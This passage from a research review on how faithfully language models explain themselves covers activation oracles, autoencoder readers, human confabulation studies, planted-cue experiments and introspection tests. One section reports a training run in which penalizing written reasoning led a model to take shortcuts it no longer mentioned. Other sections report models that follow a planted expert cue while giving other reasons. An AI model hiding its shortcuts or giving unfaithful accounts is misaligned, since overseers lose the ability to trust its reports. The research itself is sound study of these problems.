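*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. There were 20 possible words, and each oracle faced 6,000 trials. It either wrote its answer freely or scored each of the 20 words. The last two columns show how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one; 50% means confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

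| Oracle | Right, free text | Right, scoring the list | Written confidence | Confidence from list scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 65% | 52% | 94% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 53% | 40% | 94% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 53% | 96% |

The wrong free-text answers were rarely other words from the list. The oracles usually wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, often echoing the question. These are default answers, and they aren't concrete either. In a third to a half of the same trials, scoring the words on the list identified the right one, so the oracle had the information but gave a generic answer instead. Torrielli and colleagues explain that generic words take up probability that would otherwise go to the secret word, and a fixed list removes this competition.

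The oracles' written confidence was also a default. Gemma 2 wrote "100" on almost every trial, and Qwen3.6 was on average more confident when it was wrong. The underlying probabilities were more useful. Comparing the probabilities of five labels from "very low" to "very high" gave a usable signal in all four oracles, even though "very high" was almost always the most likely label. Someone who can't list the possible answers can ask the same question twenty times and measure how often the oracle's answers agree. This agreement rate ranked right answers above wrong ones 72% to 89% of the time.

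An oracle can also learn to leave out a specific word. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on the activations of models with a secret word, expecting that the oracles might specialize in those models. On models that gave hints freely and had been trained only on the secret-word game, an ordinary oracle named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle.

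A simple frequency prior would predict the opposite, because the secret word was present in the activations throughout that oracle's training. But the answers the oracle learned to give were about other things. A constant signal doesn't help distinguish one training answer from another, so the oracle may have learned to ignore it. If so, a reader's defaults depend on what is common in the answers it learned, and something common only in its input may become harder to report.

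### Descriptions that need only be recognizable

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, don't need anyone to supply the right answers. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a short description $z$. A second, the reconstructor, has only the description and tries to recover the activation. The verbalizer's reward is higher when the reconstruction $\hat h(z)$ is closer to the original:

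$$r(h,z)=-\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

Both models first learn from summaries Claude wrote of the text before each activation. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to that early style so its descriptions remain readable. This also gives it typical phrases to fall back on.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found such fallbacks when they applied these readers to the difference between a model with a secret word and the original model. For a small Qwen model, at least one of the reader's four descriptions mentioned "book" in 40% of the cases where the secret was a different word. "Song" was another frequent false positive, so both words seemed easy to detect when they were the secret.

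The readers had been trained on single activations, not differences, which may have made the defaults more visible. Extra training on differences raised the rate of correct words on new secrets from 9.2% to 35.8%. It also removed a tendency to mention "leaf" but introduced a tendency to mention "snow", which appeared in up to 12.6% of descriptions for some models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend comparing each description with those for other fine-tuned models before drawing conclusions from it. This comparison would show that mentioning "book" is a tendency of the reader.

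Other errors are more specific. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the descriptions from four publicly released readers against the text that had produced the activations. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of their claims. Yet the descriptions were informative enough for a judge model, given nothing else, to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options 97% to 99% of the time.

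One example suggests how both can be true. The text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The surnames contain fragments of "Grizzell", but the first names are ordinary American ones. The model seems to have had partial information and filled the gaps with common material, though this is a single case. Checking descriptions against the text is also limited, because a claim could be true of the model's internal state without appearing in the text.

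When Lek and colleagues trained their own readers, unsupported claims became *more* common as reconstruction improved. The reward explains why this can happen. It pays for any wording that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the wording is true, and it ignores some true information. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that fit a description, and every activation has length 1, the lowest possible average error is

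$$2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

If an activation could point up, down, left or right, the description "horizontal" would rule out two of the four directions. But left and right average to zero, so the description would score no better than an empty one. Lek and colleagues changed the task so that the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise, which makes ruling out directions helpful. This change kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims, but it doesn't reward truth directly.

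Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that it is correct about what the activation does. The two models could succeed using a private code in which "lighthouse" meant tax fraud, and only the early summaries and the style penalty discourage this.

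Researchers can check an explanation by intervening on the network. When Claude names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas becomes active before Claude answers "Austin". Researchers replaced that feature with one for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento". The test could have failed if the feature had not represented the state. Anthropic's researchers ran similar tests on some of their readers' descriptions of activations. According to one description, Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and converted the change back into activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

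Even a successful intervention may not show which description of a state is correct. Anthropic's readers sometimes describe a model as believing that someone is testing it, and steering the model toward or away from such awareness changes these descriptions as expected. Šekrst and Geld point out that steering would have the same effect if the state only registered how artificial the prompt looked. "It believes this is a test" is the more familiar description, so a reader with a prior toward familiar descriptions would produce it in either case.

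## Experiments in which the real cause of a choice is known

Researchers can plant the cause of a choice much as they plant a concept. They add something to a situation, measure how much it changes what people or models choose, and then ask them to explain their choices. Psychologists did this with people long before anyone did it with language models.

### How people explain choices that an experimenter influenced

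In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Students who had learned this pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. When asked why they gave their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall them. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

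Some of these reasons may have been right. Even among students who hadn't learned the pairs, 10% gave the target words, so about half of those who gave one after learning the pairs would probably have done so anyway, perhaps because Tide is so well known. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that another influence may often have mattered more than the one they were studying.

The same defense works less well for their study of stockings. They laid out four identical pairs and asked 52 passersby which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied it to avoid looking silly.

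People can also credit the wrong influence. In a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Maier, participants had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and within 45 seconds they typically thought of making a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned this hint. Some participants had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which had not helped anyone solve the problem. All of them credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any role.

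Nisbett and Wilson then compared such reports with the guesses of outsiders. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read the file of an applicant for a counseling job. The experimenters varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee during the interview, or had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who had not seen the file said how such facts would influence their own ratings. The table gives the correlations between the readers' and observers' average answers, and between the readers' answers and the measured effects.

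| Rating | Readers and observers | Readers and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were accurate about what influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. For the other ratings, the readers' accounts bore little relation to what had influenced them, yet still resembled the observers' guesses. Each correlation was calculated from only five facts, so the exact values mean little, and averaging hides anything that individual readers knew about themselves. Still, the readers and observers probably made the same mistakes because they drew on the same beliefs.

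### Plausible reasons and frequent reasons

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by judging how plausible it is that a certain kind of thing would cause that kind of response, not by remembering what influenced them. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may have considered why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that nobody they strongly disliked was there. Some of these beliefs about causes are explicit rules, and others come from culture, experience or a resemblance between the cause and the effect. When the belief happens to fit the case, the explanation is correct, but an outsider could have given the same one.

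A language model could give the same explanation without having been to a party, because its training text contains many explanations of why people enjoy them. This makes Nisbett and Wilson's theory the closest human counterpart to a frequency prior. But their theory is about how well a reason fits, not how often people give it. Nisbett and Wilson compare it with the error of judging that someone is a librarian because the person resembles one, while ignoring how few librarians there are. A frequency prior would take the number of librarians into account. To separate fit from frequency, an experiment would need a reason that fits the choice well but that people rarely give.

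The theory shares one prediction with a frequency prior, which is that people's explanations should become more stereotyped as time passes and they forget what was present when they chose. Nisbett and Wilson do not test this. They also expect people to be especially likely to miss the effects of position and order, because these seem absurd as reasons for liking something. This may be one reason why a model's training text so rarely names the order of the options as a cause.

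### Explanations of a choice nobody made

Nisbett and Wilson mostly compared groups, so they could seldom prove that a particular person's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to do this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most 26% of the switches. In most of the other switched trials, they explained a choice they had not made, which Johansson and colleagues call choice blindness.

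Some of these explanations were demonstrably false, such as when someone who had picked a blond woman said they had chosen the woman in the new photograph for her dark hair. Others fit only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn. Others were too general to link to either photograph, such as those that mentioned the woman's nose or personality. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between those explanations and the rest.

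The demonstrably false reasons were based on the photograph the participant was holding, so they were not a stock answer that would be the same for every photograph. They resemble the factual errors a model makes when it follows something in the question.

A later study allows a rough check on whether people's confabulations are especially common or concrete. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, compared the wording of 163 explanations that followed an unnoticed switch with 228 ordinary ones. Only two of several dozen comparisons showed a significant difference. Among the longer explanations, confabulated ones had slightly fewer nouns (7.8% of words, against 8.9%) and fewer positive adjectives (3.7% against 4.7%). Neither difference appeared in the 2005 explanations. The method could detect differences in wording, since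 it found more than twenty between men and women in the same collection.

If confabulation pushed people toward stock reasons, confabulated explanations should contain fewer rare words and a less varied vocabulary than ordinary ones. Johansson and colleagues found no significant difference in either. Nouns for visible details, such as "eyebrows" and "earrings", made up 4.6% of the words in the longer confabulated explanations and 5.2% in the ordinary ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

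This is weak evidence against a special tendency toward common or concrete reasons, because people can express a stock reason in unusual words. Ordinary explanations may also be just as stereotyped. Johansson and colleagues raised this possibility in 2005, suggesting that confabulation might be the norm and that truthful reporting might be what needs proof.

### When people's reports are reliable

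*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review was selective and that their participants may have been responding to signs of what the experimenters expected. It also objects to the comparison with observers. One reason to agree is that a participant who remembers an influence and an observer who guesses it correctly will give the same answer. This could explain why the two groups agreed about the ratings of intelligence, but not why they made the same errors about other ratings.

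Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accept many of the findings but reject the idea that people's reports about their thinking are generally worthless. They argue that people can report what they paid attention to while it is still in short-term memory, but have to infer an answer when asked about something they never paid attention to or have since forgotten.

Many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed encouraged participants to infer the causes of their behavior rather than remember them. Some experimenters waited too long before asking for an explanation. Others asked participants why they had behaved differently from another group, a comparison the participants had never made. People can also answer a question such as "Why do you suppose you did?" without remembering anything.

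Ericsson and Simon point out that reports are much better under other conditions. In one study, people gave reasons for where they were placing cards, and the reasons matched the placements in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. In Maier's experiment, everyone who described solving the problem in more than one step mentioned the hint. The people who left it out said the solution had come to them all at once. Ericsson and Simon also quote an older warning that a report is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains", so if a report doesn't mention a cause, that is poor evidence that the cause had no effect.

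Both sides therefore agree that people infer a reason when they have no information about the real one, but they disagree about how often that happens. The frequency may depend partly on how someone asks. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013) describes a repeat of the choice experiment in which an expert guided some participants through a description of their choice. These participants detected the switch in 80% of cases. However, detecting the switch only requires remembering what they chose, which is easier than knowing why they chose it.

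### Planted cues in language models

Singh et al. and Šekrst and Geld both treat this human research as a warning about models' reports. Experimenters can repeat the basic design with a model by planting a cue in the prompt, measuring how much the cue changes the answer, and checking whether the model mentions it.

Eftekharizadeh takes the method from Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models' written reasoning could systematically leave out a feature that had biased their answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) extended this work to reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. When these models used a hint, they acknowledged it in only a minority of cases. Ericsson and Simon consider thinking aloud the best source of reports from people. Writing out steps is the closest thing a model has to thinking aloud, and it still leaves out real causes.

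Eftekharizadeh studied explanations that models write after answering, which are self-explanations in the sense used here. Each model answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, once as written and once after the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. The effect of this cue is $p_1-p_0$, where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are how often the model chose X with and without the cue. The subtraction is necessary because the models chose X about 22% of the time even without the cue. To get an explanation, Eftekharizadeh added "Why did you choose (X)? Because" and let the model continue for up to 48 tokens.

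| Model | Effect of the cue | Explanations crediting the expert | When the model followed the cue | When it resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% | 1.84% | 1.12% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% | 0.53% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% | 3.12% | 16.70% |

A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed a smaller effect of about 30 points and credited the expert in at most 1.8% of its explanations.

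The omissions are harder to excuse than those in the detergent study because a larger share of the choices depended on the cue. With the cue, the three models in the table chose the named option 86% to 90% of the time, so about three-quarters of those choices depended on the expert. In the detergent study, about half of the students' "Tide" answers depended on the cue.

Mentioning the expert was also a poor guide to the expert's influence. Qwen3 8B mentioned the expert more than five times as often when it resisted the suggestion as when it followed it. Eftekharizadeh describes the mentions made when it resisted as disagreement with the cue but does not explain them. Including them makes the overall rate of 6.43% overstate faithfulness, which depends on whether a model names the expert after following the advice.

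The short length limit may have cut off some mentions of the expert. Eftekharizadeh used software to find mentions, read every hit by hand and then did a much broader search of the remaining explanations. Of the eight mentions that the software had missed, seven broke off just before the word for the expert. Longer explanations might credit the expert more often, though the rates would have to rise a great deal to match the size of the effect. All four models are also small by current standards.

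Nisbett and Wilson's theory does not predict this omission well. They expect people to report a cause that is both conspicuous and plausible, and an expert's opinion at the top of the question is both. One possible reason for the omission is that people who justify an answer in writing usually argue for it. A model that continued "Why did you choose (B)? Because" in the most typical way would argue for B whether or not an expert had endorsed it. A frequency prior would predict this, but Eftekharizadeh's experiment did not test that explanation.

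### Whether the explanation used the cue

A model may use the expert's opinion while computing its explanation without naming the expert. Eftekharizadeh used three kinds of test to look for this inside the networks. Each included a control to check whether an effect depended on *which* option the expert had named, since almost any disturbance to a network changes its output a little.

One test looked for a small group of network components that carried the cue's influence on the explanation. The same procedure had found such a group for a different cue's influence on answers, with 24 of 476 components accounting for 91% of the effect. For explanations, the best components did only 1.85 times as well as comparable random ones, short of the required factor of 2, and the effect was too weak to measure reliably.

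In another test, copying activations from the computation that produced the answer into the one that produced the explanation shifted the explanation's predicted words by 0.194. Copying them from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted the words by 0.189, so the shift hardly depended on the expert's choice.

The main test began by finding a direction in the activations that tracked which option the expert had named. The estimated directions accounted for 94% to 97% of the relevant variation in new questions. Eftekharizadeh then removed this direction from the activations at the point where the model gives its answer, and measured how far the first word of the explanation moved toward what it would have been if the expert had named another option. For comparison, the same procedure produced a direction from scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert's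 choice. The key quantity is

$$R=\frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}$$

where $\theta$ is the effect of the real direction and $\theta_0$ the effect of the scrambled one. To pass, a model needed a real effect that was clearly different from zero, a control effect close to zero and a ratio reliably below 0.5.

None of the three main models passed the test. In Qwen3 1.7B, removing the real direction had no detectable effect. In Qwen3 8B, replacing the direction instead of removing it had an effect about 0.01% as large as that of changing the cue. The largest effect was in Llama 3.2 3B, at 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, but the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of it. The more usual control, a random direction with similar statistical properties, would not have revealed this problem.

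The fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, passed the replacement version, but the change to its activations was about three times as large as with the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as with the random one. The size of the change could therefore explain the result.

Eftekharizadeh concludes that causal access is "not established", a weaker claim than that the models have no access. Each failed intervention changed the network in only one way, at one place and one strength. The opinion might affect the explanation through other components, or in a form that a single direction does not capture. Eftekharizadeh also chose the layers where the expert's choice was easiest to read. In two of the models, these were the second and third layers, close to where the words enter the network, and the explanation may use the information elsewhere.

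A pass would not have settled the matter either, because changing the option the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain. An effect on the explanation could come from that agreement alone.

These tests do not show whether the models lacked usable information about the cause or had it and gave another reason anyway. The network clearly contained information about the expert's choice, but this is unsurprising because the sentence was still in the prompt.

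### Whether the substitute reasons are common

These experiments show that people and models leave out the real causes of their choices, but provide much less evidence about what kinds of reasons are given instead. None of the studies classified the substitute reasons by how common they are, so they cannot show that a frequency prior produced them. Eftekharizadeh recorded whether each explanation credited the expert, but did not classify the reasons the models gave instead. The choice-blindness studies sorted explanations by detail, emotion and wording. Nisbett and Wilson came closest by comparing participants with observers, but that comparison shows which reasons outsiders expect, not how often people give them.

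A coding study could test this. It would need decisions with a limited number of recognizable reasons, such as the decisions on loan applications in the earlier example. Logic puzzles would be less suitable because each wrong answer needs its own argument. The experimenters would plant a cause outside the usual reasons, such as the order of the files, and run each case with and without it to find the decisions it changed.

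They would also have to measure how common each reason is before reading the model's explanations. One way is to show people a summary of each application and the decision, without the planted cause, and count the reasons they suggest. Coders who did not know which files contained a planted cause would then sort the model's explanations into the same list of reasons. For the $n$ explanations that omit the real cause, the experimenters could calculate

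$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p(r_i)-\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{s\in S_i}\log p(s)\right]$$

Here $r_i$ is the reason in explanation $i$, $p$ is how often people gave each reason, and $S_i$ is the set of substitute reasons that the file would support. $D$ would be about zero if the model picked among those reasons with equal probability, and positive if it favored common ones. For example, if people gave low income 50% of the time, high debt 30% and short credit history 20%, a model that gave reasons at the same rates would score about 0.14, and one that always gave low income would score about 0.48. This comparison has a chance baseline, which the popularity figures for film directors and birthplaces lacked.

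A positive score would not be enough, because a common reason may also be the most convincing one for a particular file. The experimenters should also show the model the same file without the planted cause, present the same decision as its own, and ask for its reasons. If it gives the same reasons, the explanation probably comes from the file and the decision alone. They could also plant two causes that change equally many decisions but differ in how often people cite them, such as a colleague's advice and the order of the files. If the model has a frequency prior, it should name the advice more often. Coders could also rate how concrete the reasons are, comparing only reasons that are about equally common.

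Later work gives models random preferences that no one could predict from common sense, and uses feature attribution when experimenters cannot plant a cause.

### Silence that training produces

A model may also leave out a cause because its training discouraged it from writing about that cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

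The drop in how often the model mentioned its shortcuts is unlikely to come from a frequency prior or from missing information, because the model mentioned more of them before training penalized it for doing so. The figures concern reasoning that comes before an answer, but the same could happen to self-explanations. For example, if the people who rate answers prefer arguments to appeals to authority, training could teach a model not to write that it followed an expert. There is no direct evidence that this happened to the models Eftekharizadeh tested.

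Training pressure and a frequency prior predict different omissions. Training pressure should make a model leave out whatever its training penalized, even if people often give that reason. A frequency prior should make it leave out unusual causes, even harmless ones such as the order of the files. An experimenter could penalize a model for mentioning one common cause and compare its explanations before and after. If the model stops naming that cause but still names equally common ones, the penalty is the better explanation.

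Training and a frequency prior could also both affect the same explanation. A model that has learned in training not to mention the real cause still has to write something, and a frequency prior may determine which reason it gives. A high score in the coding study would then show that the substitute reasons were common, but not that the prior had caused the omission.

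## Tests that separate self-knowledge from common sense

A model can give the real reason for a choice without knowing anything about itself. In the experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, observers who had never seen the applicant's file were as accurate about what influenced the intelligence ratings as the readers who had made them. A model that names low income as its reason for rejecting a loan may be right only because low income is the usual reason.

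Researchers have two controls for separating self-knowledge from common sense. They can make the correct answer arbitrary, for example by giving a model randomly drawn preferences, so that knowing what people usually prefer doesn't help. They can also compare the model with an outsider, usually another model, that has the same information. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that Gemini's estimate of its own sampling temperature fails this second test, because another model does just as well.

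An outsider can reason about the particular case instead of just repeating the most common answer. So if an outsider matches the model, the model's answer didn't require self-knowledge, but the model didn't necessarily fall back on the most common answer.

### Preferences drawn at random

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters. Each character made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, was always shopping for a condo. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the character preferred the option with the higher score:

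$$U(o)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i\,o_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, rescaled so that attributes are comparable, and $w_i$ is a weight the researchers drew at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings. The researchers gave the models 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then worked out from new choices which weights the models were actually using. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the ones in use at 0.54 and 0.50. The weights reported by the same models without fine-tuning had almost no correlation with those weights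 (0.10 and −0.01).

The fine-tuned models' reports contained information that a prior could not supply, because reporting what people usually want would have produced correlations about as low as those of the untuned models. The reports were still far from exact, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only 29% of the variation in the reported weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models further on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Blind guessing could not have produced this gain, because the weights of the other 50 characters cannot be predicted from those of the first 50. The training also improved the models' reports about decisions that fine-tuning had not shaped, although their preferences in those decisions were not random.

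One objection is that the models had only stored a fact. While learning to choose for Macbeth, a network might also learn the sentence "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" and repeat it when asked, without using any information about how it chooses. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether their own models introspected, and they raise a similar possibility about an earlier study by Betley and colleagues, in which models that had learned to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking.

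The objection matters most if the description and the preference are stored separately, because then one could change without the other. If the choice and the report draw on the same stored preference, the report depends on what caused the choice. That is enough for introspection in the weaker sense, even if the model never observes itself choosing.

### How accurate reports emerge

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau looked for this shared source in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026). They repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models and tracked the models' reports through training. Before any fine-tuning, all but the smallest model already described their own preferences more accurately than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports. For example, a model might prefer quiet washing machines and say so, as most people would.

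Random preferences broke this agreement at first. In an early version of the 32-billion-parameter model, the choices followed the new preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but the reports correlated with those choices at only about 0.25, so the model was acting on preferences it could not accurately describe. In a later version the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

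If the model went on describing ordinary human preferences in the meantime, its reports would be a clear case of a default answer, but Atkinson and colleagues do not compare the early reports with those of the untuned model. Either way, a default is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up *negatively* correlated with their choices, and a fixed default should be unrelated to random weights. In a single run where the large model could reason in writing before reporting, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout.

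The accurate and inaccurate versions stored the preferences in different places. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the newly trained weights a few layers at a time, the accurate version responded five to six layers earlier. They suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words can only use preferences stored early enough to reach them.

A second experiment supports this. The 14-billion-parameter model could not report its preferences accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. When they trained only later layers, the correlations were around zero or negative. This fits the earlier evidence that a network can contain a lot of information about itself that never reaches the computation that produces its words.

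To test for a shared source, the researchers built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one started from the accurate version and the other from the inaccurate one. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every newly trained component contributed to the choice and to the report, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means the patterns match and 0 means they are unrelated, similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. When the researchers switched on only the components that mattered most for one task, the inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many as the accurate models to recover the same share of performance on the other task.

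This answers part of the objection about stored facts, since the accurate models used some of the same weights to choose and to report. But the scores of the two groups overlapped, so the method cannot confirm self-knowledge in an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", right for reasons unconnected to its choices. The main training run is also atypical, because they picked its settings from 15 random combinations partly based on how accurate the reports were.

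Another way to test for a stored fact is to change the behavior and see whether the report changes too. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to say whether its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were missing. The training examples described the model's behavior before this training. Training shifted that behavior slightly, so some of the examples became out of date.

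When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behavior 79% of the time on exam questions with hints, 82% on judgments about users' personal conflicts and 63% on refusals. A model that had memorized its training data would have favored the old behavior. The effect required a penalty that kept the model's behavior close to the original. Without it, the explanations fit the old behavior better.

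### Comparing a model with an outsider

The usual form of the outsider test comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether the next number they wrote would be even or what the second letter of their reply would be. The models had to respond at once, without writing the answer out first.

Binder and colleagues compared the results with a baseline that always gives the most common answer to each type of question, as a pure frequency prior would. Before fine-tuning, the models scored about the same as this baseline, and only GPT-4o was slightly above it. This does not prove they were giving the most common answer, since different mistakes can produce the same score. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, GPT-4o improved from 32.6% to 49.4% on new tasks.

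The researchers then trained a second model on the same kind and number of examples of the first model's behavior. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the gap cannot come from one of them being more capable.

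Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might work out its reply internally and then read off the second letter. This would explain why the models did no better than the baseline at predicting features of longer replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. It also limits what the result means for self-explanations, because a model that can predict its reply may still not know why it would give that reply.

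The advantage in predicting one's own behavior disappeared on a question closer to "why". Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Both did much better than the 50% baseline, so Llama's behavior followed a learnable pattern, but Llama had no special access to it.

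Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model is always more similar to itself than to any other model. Suppose Llama and GPT-4o each predict Llama's next word by giving the word they rate most probable. Llama will be right more often, even though neither has introspected. A fair test should therefore compare Llama with a model nearly identical to it.

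Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers that started their training. They measured each model's preference between two similar sentences in two ways. The direct measure was the difference in the probabilities that the model gave them,

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

and the other was the model's answer when asked which sentence was better English. If a model had privileged access, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a near copy.

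The correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within the same model. After Song and colleagues adjusted for how similar the models were, models showed no advantage on themselves. The result was the same when the models had to choose the next word, even in strings of random words with no right answer.

This test is stricter than Binder and colleagues', but it also measures something different. The models were not trained to predict their own behavior, and they were asked which sentence was better, not which one they were more likely to write. A model could answer well without accessing its own probabilities. The experiment is therefore better evidence that such judgments are not self-reports than that models cannot report on themselves.

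Later outsider tests have had mixed results. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that models without special training predicted their own behavior somewhat better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021), on tasks such as naming a later word of their own reply. The comparison did not adjust for similarity, so Song and colleagues' objection applies. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model learned to judge claims about how their behavior would change if the prompt were different. Each judged claims about itself no better than the other model did after the same training.

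*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which calls what models say about themselves generic, reports a case where an outside model predicted other models' behavior better than they did. When models predicted their own results on a set of evaluations from an abstract description, the correlation with their real behavior was only 0.04. It rose to 0.19 when they also saw a record of their past behavior, which contained the useful information. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 using the same records.

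### Whether explanations help predict behavior

Most of these tests ask for a letter, a number or a yes or no. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the outsider test to explanations in ordinary sentences. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a similar patient who differed in at most two features. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

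$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. The explanations removed between 11.0% and 36.5% of the errors. No explanation could have removed all of them, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3 32B, explanations could have removed at most about 78% of the errors, and they removed about 36%.

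A stock explanation could also produce a gain. An explanation that lists the patient's chest pain as a factor gives the predictor useful information even if the model would list it for any patient. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The last column is the second gain divided by the first.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations | Share of the gain that the other model's explanations also gave |
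|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

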